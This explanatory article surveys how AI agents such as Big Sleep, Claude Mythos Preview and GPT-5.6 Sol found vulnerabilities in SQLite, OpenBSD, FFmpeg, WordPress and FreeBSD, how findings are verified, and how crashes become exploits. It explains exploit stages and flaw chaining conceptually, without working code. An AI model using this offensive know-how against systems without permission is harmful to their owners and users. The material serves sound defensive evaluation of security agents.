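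When source code was unavailable, Anthropic had Mythos Preview reconstruct a plausible version from the compiled program, search it for flaws, and check suspected flaws against the original program. Carlini and colleagues say this turned up flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but none had a public fix when they wrote, so outsiders had little evidence to check.

With a service running on someone else's server, an agent may have only the responses to its requests. It could log in to the hotel's website as one guest, ask for another guest's booking and see what comes back. This can expose a missing check very directly. But a refusal tells the agent little about why the server refused, and the agent can't tell how much of the program it has left untested. (Without the owner's permission, such a test is also an attack.)

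### Big Sleep and SQLite

In October 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found a memory corruption flaw in the database program SQLite. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses the special value −1 for a row's own identifier. One function used the column number to choose a position in a short list without allowing for −1, so the program wrote to memory before the start of the list.

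People prepared much of the search. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that remained unfixed. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, formed a rather vague theory about how SQLite plans certain queries and adapted a test that came with one of the changes. The test failed because it needed an extension that wasn't installed. The agent searched the code for a built-in alternative, wrote a new test and crashed the program, though in a different function from the one it had set out to examine. It explained the cause clearly only after the crash. Google Project Zero observed that human researchers work this way too.

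By the team's account, SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it had appeared in an official release. Big Sleep had therefore found a recent flaw, not one that experts had overlooked for years. Existing fuzzers had missed it partly because of how people had set them up. OSS-Fuzz tested a version of SQLite without the relevant extension, and another fuzzing program contained a copy of the function from before the mistake.

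The team then fuzzed a suitable version for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. The fuzzer could find it quickly only if it started from an example very close to the input that caused the crash. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as its agent. At that stage, Big Sleep had shown that an agent could find such a flaw, but hadn't shown that agents were better than fuzzers at finding them.

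### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, but it didn't let them run code.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends. If some go missing, the receiver can report which ranges have arrived, so the sender resends only the rest. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998. It keeps a list of the gaps, deletes a gap when the missing bytes arrive, and adds a new one to the end of the list if necessary. Mythos Preview found a case in which a single message could make OpenBSD delete the only gap in the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which would crash the machine.

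This could happen, though it seemed to require an impossible number, one that came both before the gap and after the highest byte received so far. TCP's numbers start again from zero when they run out, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD determined which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose the gap is at 1 on a 12-hour clock and the highest byte received is at 3. The number 8 then comes before the gap, because 1 is five hours after 8, and also after the highest byte, because 8 is five hours after 3. Real traffic doesn't contain numbers this far apart, but a stranger could send one, and OpenBSD would accept it because it checked only the end of each reported range and not the start.

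The missing check was harmless in most cases, so an expert who noticed it could reasonably have ignored it. To trigger the crash, a fuzzer would have had to create exactly one gap and then send a number about halfway around a range that wraps around. Neither step causes a crash on its own, so a fuzzer that completed one would have little sign that it was making progress.

The FFmpeg flaw also depends on a number that never occurs in normal use. Many services use FFmpeg to process video, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such software. In the common video format H.264, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Each entry starts as 65,535, which means "no slice". A normal frame has a handful of slices. If someone makes a video with 65,536 slices in one frame, the last one gets the number 65,535, and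 FFmpeg treats an empty position outside the picture as part of that slice. It then writes a few bytes outside the intended memory.

The FFmpeg vulnerability is 16 years old. FFmpeg's developers made the underlying mistake in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers must have run the surrounding code a huge number of times. Copying the value 65,535 into the file would probably not have helped them, because FFmpeg numbers slices by counting them, so the file must contain that many slices. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

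In both cases, the agent received an initial prompt and no human help afterwards, although people had built the harness, chosen the targets and paid for the runs. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand searches of OpenBSD, which produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The search that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search would find it. The FFmpeg work took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

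The account of both flaws comes from the company that makes the model. The company says OpenBSD has patched its flaw, which would be good evidence that the developers accepted the report. It also says FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three other flaws found in the same search.

### wp2shell

Outsiders have confirmed more about wp2shell, two flaws in WordPress that together allowed remote code execution. WordPress, which is software for publishing websites, has more than 500 million installations by some estimates. An attacker didn't need a login, help from a user or a vulnerable plug-in. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how its researcher Adam Kues found the chain with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

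WordPress lets a visitor send several requests in one batch. It first checks every request and then carries them all out, matching each one to the function that handles it. In CVE-2026-63030, a malformed request left the list of functions one entry short, so WordPress could check a request under one function's rules and then pass it to another function. The other flaw, CVE-2026-60137, was in code that inserted a value into a database query and relied on an earlier check to make sure the value was safe. The first flaw let an attacker get around that check and inject their own text into the query. From there, a long series of steps led to an administrator account, which can install plug-ins that run code. Rapid7 notes that neither flaw alone would let someone without a login run code.

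These flaws were recent. WordPress introduced the batch feature in 2020, but only versions 6.9 and 7.0 had the full chain, and version 6.8 had just the database flaw, according to the WordPress release notes (2026).

Kues's instructions were much more elaborate than Anthropic's one-paragraph prompt. He adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published after the same model reportedly solved a well-known mathematical conjecture. He told up to four agents at a time to try different kinds of attack, keep a list of what they had tried, and move on when an approach stalled. Some agents had to challenge the others' findings. He removed WordPress's change history and forbade the agents to look for hints online, because he wanted a new flaw, not one that had already been fixed. He also told the agents as a fact that the code contained a flaw leading to remote code execution, though he had no way of knowing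 this, and told them to spend at least six hours before giving up.

When Kues came back, the agents reported finding a way to inject text into database queries without logging in. He had doubts, so he installed a standard copy of WordPress on a server and asked the model to get the administrator's e-mail address, which it did within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to remote code execution, and about four hours later the model found a way. Kues spent the next day working out what it had done. The search took just over ten hours and used half the weekly allowance of a $200 subscription, worth about $25.

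WordPress released a fix on 17 July 2026 and credited Kues. Two other security teams, Calif and Hacktron, had reproduced the full chain by the time Searchlight Cyber published its account. The security company Wordfence confirmed in its own tests that the database injection was central to the chain. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote in ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026) that a flaw of this type had appeared only a few times in the software's 23 years. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) called the chain the first of its kind in the WordPress core in nearly ten years.

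So the chain was almost certainly real and serious. But the ten hours, the $25 and the division of work between Kues and the model come from Searchlight Cyber's own account. Kues also says that no researcher could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI. That may well be true, but he had no comparison to test it with. WordPress credited a separate team with reporting a database injection flaw, without saying how they found it, so other people may have been able to find at least part of the chain.

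### Where the gain comes from

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) tested 16 language models on 5,000 code samples and found them only modestly effective at detecting flaws. By October 2025, agents had found, proved and patched flaws in real software without human intervention, according to Lbath and colleagues. The improvement could come from better models, tools, longer searches or better harnesses.

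Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The word "explicitly" may leave room for practice on related tasks such as debugging. The model probably accounts for much of the gain, since Anthropic used the same simple harness as in its earlier searches for flaws. In a separate internal test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. These are Anthropic's own figures, and many of the crashes may not matter for security.

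Tools matter because they let an agent discard wrong ideas. Big Sleep probably needed to run SQLite to get from its vague theory to the actual flaw. But agents can also find flaws without running the program. Galea Curmi and Wilde told their agents only to read the code, and the agents still found many flaws that later checks confirmed. Having a tool also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. In the same study, some models had a tool for looking up which functions call which others. GPT-5.5 used it in every batch of files where it was available, while Google's small Gemma model used it in about one batch in eleven. Yet GPT-5.5 found more flaws when its prompt included the same kind of information instead.

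Repeating a search many times can make an unlikely discovery likely. If each search had a 0.3% chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand independent searches would find it with a probability of about 95%. (The 0.3% is invented, and searches by the same model aren't really independent.) But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because fuzzers had been testing FFmpeg for years at a rate no agent can match. Extra attempts help only if each has a realistic chance of success, which depends on the model.

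The best evidence on harnesses comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde, who used DeepSec to search the code of a real product that passes requests to language models. The product's flaws were not public at the time, so the models were unlikely to be repeating published reports from their training data. Each model reviewed its own findings, a model from a different family checked them again, and a further step was designed to demonstrate that the flaws were real.

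One experiment tested four models with three versions of the harness. The simplest had only a short prompt asking for vulnerabilities. The second, the engineered prompt, added a role, a list of about 27 kinds of flaw and advice on avoiding false alarms. The third also included a call graph, which maps which functions call which others and was made with the analysis tool CodeQL. The table gives the number of confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs, with the cost of a run in brackets.

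| Model | Short prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 ($100) | 86.5 ($108) | 80.0 ($107) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6) | 91.5 ($20) | 87.0 ($5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13) | 71.5 ($71) | 42.0 ($24) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 ($0.12) | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) |

The study's main comparison, between the first and last columns, gives more weight to severe flaws. The richest harness improved Gemma's result on this measure by 86%, GLM's by 36%, Composer's by 20% and GPT-5.5's by only 2%. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that weaker models stop too early when they have only the short prompt, and that a strong model can work out much of the call graph's content by itself.

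But this comparison changes the prompt and the call graph together, and the middle column suggests that the prompt accounted for most of the improvement. The engineered prompt alone more than doubled GLM's findings. Adding the call graph to it helped only Gemma, and the other three models found fewer flaws. GLM's runs with the engineered prompt alone also cost five times as much as those with the short prompt and three times as much as those that also had the call graph. If cost is a fair guide to effort, which is uncertain because of how the models were billed, a good prompt may help partly by keeping a model working for longer. The harness and persistence would then be overlapping explanations.

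These results come from two runs on one TypeScript codebase, and a model's count with the short prompt could change by a third between runs. The researchers also tried the call graph on 21 files from C and C++ projects with known flaws. Every model found one or two more flaws with the call graph than without it. This agrees with the first results, but it is weak evidence because the difference is small and the flaws were already public.

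Their larger experiment compared 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, all with the engineered prompt. The most expensive models did not always find the most flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind wp2shell, averaged 95 confirmed security flaws per run at $0.87 each, while Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, averaged 96 at $0.37 each. Newer versions didn't always find more either. Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, though a larger share of its reports were right, and Opus 5 found more than both. The models ran in different software with different settings, so these figures don't reliably rank the models. They also don't show which model could find a flaw as intricate as the one in OpenBSD.

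About a quarter of the flaws let someone bypass the product's policies and safeguards, and others arose because the product failed to check a user's identity or rights. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would probably not report most of these.

The 24 combinations found 265 distinct security flaws between them over two runs each. The most successful model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%), and 38 were found by only one model. A single run found, on average, between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. The researchers' wider review also confirmed 65 security flaws and other bugs that no run had reported. A company that scans its software once with one model will therefore miss flaws that another model could find, and it can't know which model an attacker will use.

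## How a suspected flaw is proved, and how often the reports are right

A language model can describe a flaw convincingly even if the flaw doesn't exist. Suppose an agent reports that the hotel booking program doesn't check the length of reservation codes, and gives the correct file and line. If every path to that line already shortens the reservation code, nobody can cause an overflow. A developer may need an afternoon to find this out, and in that time the agent can produce dozens more reports.

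Developers can avoid much of this work by asking for a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows a suspected flaw is real. For the booking program, the proof could be a travel agency's message with a 40-character code that makes the program write outside its allotted space. Anyone can send that message to a test copy of the program and watch what happens, without following the agent's reasoning.

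### What a sanitizer can settle

The memory checker in the earlier hotel example was a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program at an illegal memory access. The widely used AddressSanitizer has the compiler add a check before each read or write. It also surrounds each piece of data with a strip of forbidden memory. If the booking program writes a 17th byte into a 16-byte space, that byte falls in the forbidden strip, and the program stops and prints the location of the mistake. Without the sanitizer, the extra byte might land somewhere harmless and nobody would notice. The sanitizer also keeps released memory off limits for a while, so it can catch a program that uses memory after releasing it. The checks slow a program down considerably, so developers use them in testing, not on live servers.

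This makes memory corruption unusually easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues claim that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They report that all 112 bugs Anthropic found with its earlier model Opus 4.6 and sent to Firefox were real, and that they had not yet had a false alarm in FFmpeg.

But a sanitizer proves only that a particular input makes a particular program misuse memory. An agent could write a small test program that calls one of the booking program's internal functions with a value the real program never passes. The sanitizer would stop that too, though no stranger could cause it. A convincing proof therefore has to start where a stranger's data enters the program. Some benchmarks, as Galea Curmi and Wilde describe, also require that the input trigger the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one. This shows that the agent has found the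 flaw in question and not some other way to crash the program.

### Second opinions

A second agent can review reports of any kind of flaw. This takes few resources, but if the reviewer is another copy of the same model, as it was for Mythos Preview, it may overlook the same things the first agent did.

Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how often such reviews go wrong by having each model judge its own findings again in a separate session. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, but later checks found that 680 of these (55%) were correct. The share of flaws lost was smaller, because a model often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another. When each flaw is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real flaws and ordinary bugs and rejected 455, or about 10% of the total. Later checks also rejected or couldn't confirm between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security findings that the models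 kept, depending on the model.

The maintainers, the people responsible for the software, make the final decision on a report. They may know that a firewall or a login check outside the source code already blocks the attack, or that someone has already reported the flaw. They also decide what security the software is meant to provide. If a program's documentation says that only trusted administrators may supply its configuration file, a crash caused by a malicious configuration file is a bug, not a vulnerability. Maintainers can also misjudge a report, and a tired volunteer may be tempted to call a borderline flaw an ordinary bug.

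### Flaws that don't crash

A sanitizer usually can't detect a logic error. A tester can show that the booking program gives one guest another guest's passport number, but whether that is a vulnerability depends on the hotel's rule about who may see what. A receptionist should be able to open any booking, and perhaps someone who booked for a whole family should see the family's passport numbers. If the hotel has never written the rule down, neither a tool nor an agent can determine it with certainty.

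Some logic errors have effects that are clearly wrong. After the model fetched the administrator's e-mail address from a fresh WordPress installation, Adam Kues didn't need a sanitizer to believe the flaw was real. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, and built an exploit that forges certificates, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A forged certificate is good proof of a flaw because it lets an attacker's website pass for a bank's. Other cases are harder because somebody has to judge the effect, such as whether a request that keeps a server busy for three seconds counts as a way of disabling it.

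Carlini and colleagues focused on memory corruption partly because it is easy to verify. Their record with Firefox and FFmpeg is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would be right when it reports a missing login check.

### Why rare flaws cause so many false alarms

A tool that is rarely wrong about any one function can still produce mostly false reports. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a real flaw, and a tool flags 90% of the flawed functions and 1% of the clean ones. It will flag 18 flawed functions and about 100 clean ones, so only about 15% of its reports will be right.

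Real flaws reported = 0.90 × 20 = 18

False alarms = 0.01 × 9,980 = 99.8

Precision = 18 / (18 + 99.8) = **15.3%**

Precision is the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real. It is low here because the program has 499 clean functions for every flawed one, so even a small error rate on clean functions produces more false alarms than there are real flaws. If an execution check removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps all the real flaws, about five false alarms remain and precision rises to 18 / 22.99 = 78.3%.

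The result depends heavily on how many flaws the program contains. The table shows the same tool and check applied to a program whose developers have already removed all but two of its flaws.

| | 20 real flaws | 2 real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported (on average) | 18 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Precision without the check | 15% | 2% |
| False alarms after the check | 5.0 | 5.0 |
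| Precision with the check | 78% | 26% |

A larger share of the reports in the second column is wrong because the code has fewer flaws, not because the tool is worse. A precision figure from neglected code therefore doesn't apply to code that experts have examined for decades.

### A scale for autonomy and correctness

Published claims about AI agents differ in how much a person helped and in how many of the results were right. Lbath and colleagues rate the two separately in a November 2026 preprint. Their autonomy scale copies the levels for self-driving cars, which are defined by what the driver still has to do. The table gives the earliest dates they found for discovering flaws in real software.

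| Level | What the system does | Most results right | As precise as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – | – |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | – | – |
| A2 | Carries out steps that a person specifies | January 2024 | February 2025 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 | May 2025 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | June 2025 | August 2025 |
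| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many over long periods | July 2026 | Not yet shown |

The two right-hand columns correspond to correctness categories C1 and C2. At C0 most results are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most results are correct. At C2 they are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert's rate. C3 requires the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. In May 2026, Mythos Preview became the first system to reach C3 while working fully independently on a given target. Agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached A4 in April 2026 and expert precision in October.

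Having a person check the results afterwards doesn't lower the autonomy level, because the check measures whether they are correct. An agent rated A4 worked alone, but a person may still have had to sort its reports.

AI agents did most of the grading. They searched a collection of 53,057 sources and scored each combination of task and type of access twice. They had to support every score with a quotation from its source, and a script confirmed that the quotations were genuine. One agent then argued for higher ratings and another for lower ones. Finally, two authors reviewed the map, which has 128 dated steps. Of these, 85 are based on direct evidence from real software, and the others on benchmarks or inference.

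In their first comparison with the agents, the researchers scored 16 cells of the map themselves and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only ten. They then made their rules more explicit, had the agents score everything again, and agreed on the highest level in 15 of the 16 cells. But by then the researchers were reviewing the agents' answers instead of scoring from scratch, so the second figure probably overstates how often independent judges would agree. The scoring agents also ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and one of the highest ratings went to an Anthropic model. The researchers' review guards against bias here, but no outside group has repeated the exercise.

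Some dates depend on a single source. The June 2025 date for A4 comes from a company's report about its own agent, and without that report the date would be August. Either way, agents went from following prescribed steps to working alone in under two years.

### Three precision figures

The June 2025 result comes from XBOW, a security company whose agent sent reports through HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many organisations. The ratings are based on three very different tests, including this one.

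| System | Reports judged | Judged real | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's agent, June 2025 | 886 | 72% | The bounty programmes that received the reports |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | Six firms engaged by Anthropic, and Anthropic itself in a few cases |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight), October 2026 | About 106 | 94.5% | The researchers' own review process |

The targets, the judges and the filters applied before judgment all differed, so these figures are not reliable evidence of a steady improvement.

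XBOW's reports were judged by the organisations responsible for the software in question, which had the least reason of any judges to be generous. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so 72% is the precision of the agent and the staff together. About one in six of the 1,060 reports XBOW submitted had no verdict yet.

The Mythos Preview figure comes from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage, so this is not a count of proven flaws. The model rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical severity, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those. They found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. The 90.6% doesn't cover the nearly 17,000 candidates that the model rated as less severe.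 Anthropic's published "true positive rate" also reflects the firms' verdicts, and maintainers may disagree with them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Of the ledger's 2,736 entries, 202 were marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Garrity thought this cast doubt on the high precision. The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the other entries were still awaiting an outcome, and rejecting a report usually takes less time than repairing the software. The withdrawn and duplicate entries make up 9% of the ledger, which alone is consistent with a precision of around 90%. But the waiting entries may include more mistakes, and many entries had already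 passed the firms' review.

Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Either those early cases were unusual or the contractors judged more like the model than like the maintainers. Outsiders can't check most of the cases while the details are secret. The cryptographer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called this a big problem, though coordinated disclosure requires some secrecy.

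The DeepSeek figure comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of one production codebase. No maintainer confirmed the findings as a whole, and the 94.5% excludes reports that DeepSeek itself discarded. The model averaged 50 confirmed security flaws per run over two runs, which implies only about three unconfirmed reports per run. It also had the lowest error rate of the 24 combinations tested. The best of 24 noisy results is partly due to luck, so another pair of runs would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

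### What curl's maintainers received

curl transfers data over the internet and is built into an enormous number of products. The project puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, notes. Daniel Stenberg started the project nearly thirty years ago and still leads it, and he has described in unusual detail what it is like to receive AI-generated reports.

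In 2025 about 5% of the security reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. Stenberg called many of them "slop". People could generate a report with a language model and submit it unchecked in the hope of a bounty, but curl's small team still had to read it. In early 2026 the project stopped paying bounties. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk that February in which Stenberg complained about the bad reports but also said that language models sometimes find flaws other tools miss.

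The reports changed in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The project was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, before the slop arrived, and reports were coming in about twice as fast as in 2025. By May the team was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. At that rate, if 15% are confirmed, the team learns of about one new vulnerability a week and has to read six or more other reports.

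Better models are probably part of the explanation. The end of the bounty probably is too, since it removed the reward for sending careless reports. curl's figures don't show how much each contributed.

Curl's precision of 15% is far below Anthropic's 90.6%, but many of the remaining reports were useful. In 2026 about 43% of the reports to curl described a bug that wasn't a vulnerability. In one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg counted five vulnerabilities (11%), 36 ordinary bugs and three findings that were not bugs at all. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. He concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. He added that the project had become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, so curl's percentages from different years aren't fully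 comparable.

Mythos Preview didn't do better on curl in the one case Garrity describes. It reported five findings, which curl's team judged to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Five is too few for a meaningful percentage, but we would expect a low rate from the base-rate arithmetic because so many people have already searched the code. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lbath and colleagues cite a confirmed share of 97% at wolfSSL, which is also known for its security. The figures probably also depend on who checks the reports before they reach each project and on what the project calls a vulnerability.

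### What precision leaves out

Precision is the share of an agent's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of all the real flaws that it finds. A tool that correctly reports only the most obvious flaw in a program has a precision of 100%, even if it missed fifty others. Lbath and colleagues chose precision for their scale because every delivered report can be checked, whereas nobody knows how many flaws in real software an agent has missed.

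In Galea Curmi and Wilde's codebase, DeepSeek V4 Pro found 50 flaws per run, less than a fifth of the 265 that all the models found together, and even that total is incomplete. GLM-5.3 averaged 121 flaws, but 15% of its security reports failed the later checks. A team with little time to sort reports might prefer DeepSeek, while one that wants to find as many flaws as possible would do better with GLM. An earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro found 69 flaws per run with an error rate of 26%, so the newer version may be more precise partly because it reports less.

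Researchers can measure recall directly only where they already know the flaws. In a test on 21 files, each with one known flaw, GPT-5.5 found 14 of the flaws with the standard harness, Composer-2.5 found 17 and the small Gemma model found four. These figures probably overstate the models' recall, because each model received the right file to examine and the flaws were already public.

The choice of targets also limits how widely the precision figures apply. XBOW's targets were organisations that had invited reports, and the DeepSeek result comes from a single TypeScript program. An agent's developers can also choose which results to publish, and they rarely announce that it found nothing in a well-kept program. Lbath and colleagues therefore ask anyone who searches with these systems to publish the number of targets and reports behind each result. Few published claims include both numbers,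 which makes it hard to estimate how an agent would do on a program its developers didn't pick.

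## How a flaw becomes a working exploit

A proof of vulnerability shows that a flaw is real, but the flaw may still be of little use to an attacker. An overlong reservation code would usually just crash the hotel's booking program. Someone who kept sending it could keep the website offline, but couldn't read any bookings that way. To run their own code, they need the program to go wrong in a specific way and keep running afterwards.

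### From a crash to control

An exploit developer first needs an input that triggers the flaw reliably. Some flaws appear only when two parts of a program use the same piece of memory at almost the same moment, so the same input may work once and then fail a thousand times. One success is enough for a bug report, but on a live server each failed attempt may cause a crash that an administrator notices.

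The developer then needs to influence what the program holds in memory. The 40-byte message to the booking program made this unusually easy, because the sender could choose every byte and the message could reach the return address. Many flaws allow much less, such as writing one fixed value into a place that normally holds nothing important. Sometimes the developer can send other, harmless requests that make the program store something more important there.

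Next, the developer has to get past the memory protections, which often means learning where the program's code is in memory before redirecting the program to it. Some exploits instead overwrite data that the program relies on, such as the record of whether a user is an administrator, and the program acts on the altered data without being redirected. If the program has only limited rights, the attacker will usually want privilege escalation as well.

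These stages mainly describe memory corruption. The wp2shell chain, which involved none, went through WordPress's own functions instead.

### Why attackers combine flaws

A single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading or writing some memory. The Linux kernel's layout in memory is randomised, so an attacker may use one flaw to learn where things are and a second to change the record of their own permissions, as Carlini and colleagues explain. Anthropic reports that in nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws in this way to take full control of a Linux machine.

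Each extra flaw in a chain adds another step that can fail. If each of four steps worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time. Patching any one of the flaws can also break the chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

Sometimes no combination works. Mythos Preview found many memory flaws in the Linux kernel that a stranger could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Anthropic attributes this to the kernel's layers of protection. The model also found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, which would let one virtual machine write into the host computer's memory. Such a flaw is serious for cloud companies, but the model couldn't produce a working exploit for it either.

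### Anthropic's trials with Firefox and OSS-Fuzz

In April 2026, Anthropic published two trials that measured this stage. The first used flaws that Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced a working exploit 181 times. In 29 more cases it gained control of a processor register, a small slot that holds a value the processor is working on. Controlling a register is often a step towards controlling what the program does next, but it isn't a finished exploit.

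The target was a simplified copy of the Firefox process that handles web pages. Anthropic had left out the process sandbox and other layers of protection. In the real browser, an attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. The model was given the flaws instead of finding them, and Mozilla had fixed them all in Firefox 148.

The figure 181 counts successful attempts, not different exploitable flaws. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a blog post by a critic of Anthropic, claims that the result falls to 4.4% without the top two flaws. The post gives no calculation, but if the claim is right, most of the successes came from two unusually helpful flaws. The contrast with Opus 4.6 would still be large, because that model had the same flaws to work with.

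Anthropic says Mythos Preview has also built exploits against complete browsers, including one that combined four flaws and escaped the sandbox. Anthropic staff worked with the model on the later steps of at least some of these exploits. Browser makers hadn't fixed the flaws in April, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of the exploits instead. Anthropic can use the fingerprints later to show that it had the files in April, but nobody can tell from them whether the exploits work.

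The second trial covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over which instructions the program runs next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached tiers 3 and 4 a handful of times and tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets.

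Mythos Preview gained full control at ten of the 7,000 entry points, or one in 700. Even among the roughly 600 where it caused a crash, it gained full control at fewer than one in fifty. But each model had only one attempt per entry point, so more attempts would presumably have produced more successes.

The targets in this trial were simpler than real products, although Anthropic doesn't mention switching off any protections. OSS-Fuzz's small test programs pass input directly to one part of the code, which a stranger on the internet might be unable to reach. An attacker who controls which instruction runs next also has some work left to do before they have a useful exploit.

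Both trials are internal. Other developers have since partly caught up. In June 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, while producing about a third as much text.

### The FreeBSD file server

Anthropic's clearest case of remote code execution is CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system that many organisations run on servers. Computers can open files stored on another machine through NFS (Network File System), and FreeBSD's NFS server runs inside the kernel. An attacker could therefore take complete control of the server straight away, as with EternalBlue.

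The mistake is much like the one in the hotel's booking program. When FreeBSD checked the signature on an incoming message, it copied up to 400 bytes of the message into a space with room for 96. The mistake had been in the code for 17 years.

The usual protections happened not to apply. FreeBSD doesn't randomise its kernel's address, so the attacker needs no second flaw to find the code. The compiler also hadn't placed a secret value in front of this return address, because it added one only to routines that handled a certain type of data. Carlini and colleagues say that from reading the source code they might have assumed such a value made the flaw unexploitable. They learned otherwise only because the model built an exploit, so defenders have a good reason to build exploits too.

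According to Anthropic, nobody helped the model after the initial request. It used the same simple harness as in the OpenBSD search, with an added instruction to write exploits so that Anthropic could report the most serious flaws first. The model went through hundreds of files over several hours and produced a working exploit. The attack was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

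Carlini later described the work in an e-mail that flyingpenguin summarises. He had written the harness, set up a copy of FreeBSD and started the search, in which the model found the flaw and ranked it as the most serious. He then gave the model a second harness for writing exploits, and it wrote this one by itself. So Carlini chose the operating system, built the tools and apparently started both steps. The model seems to have done everything within each step, but the evidence for that comes from Anthropic.

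FreeBSD (2026) confirmed the flaw itself and published a fix on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", listed all supported versions as affected, and agreed that an attacker could run code in the kernel. But it added that the kernel is vulnerable only if an administrator has loaded a module for secure logins to the file server, a condition Anthropic's summary leaves out. So not every FreeBSD machine running NFS was open to attack.

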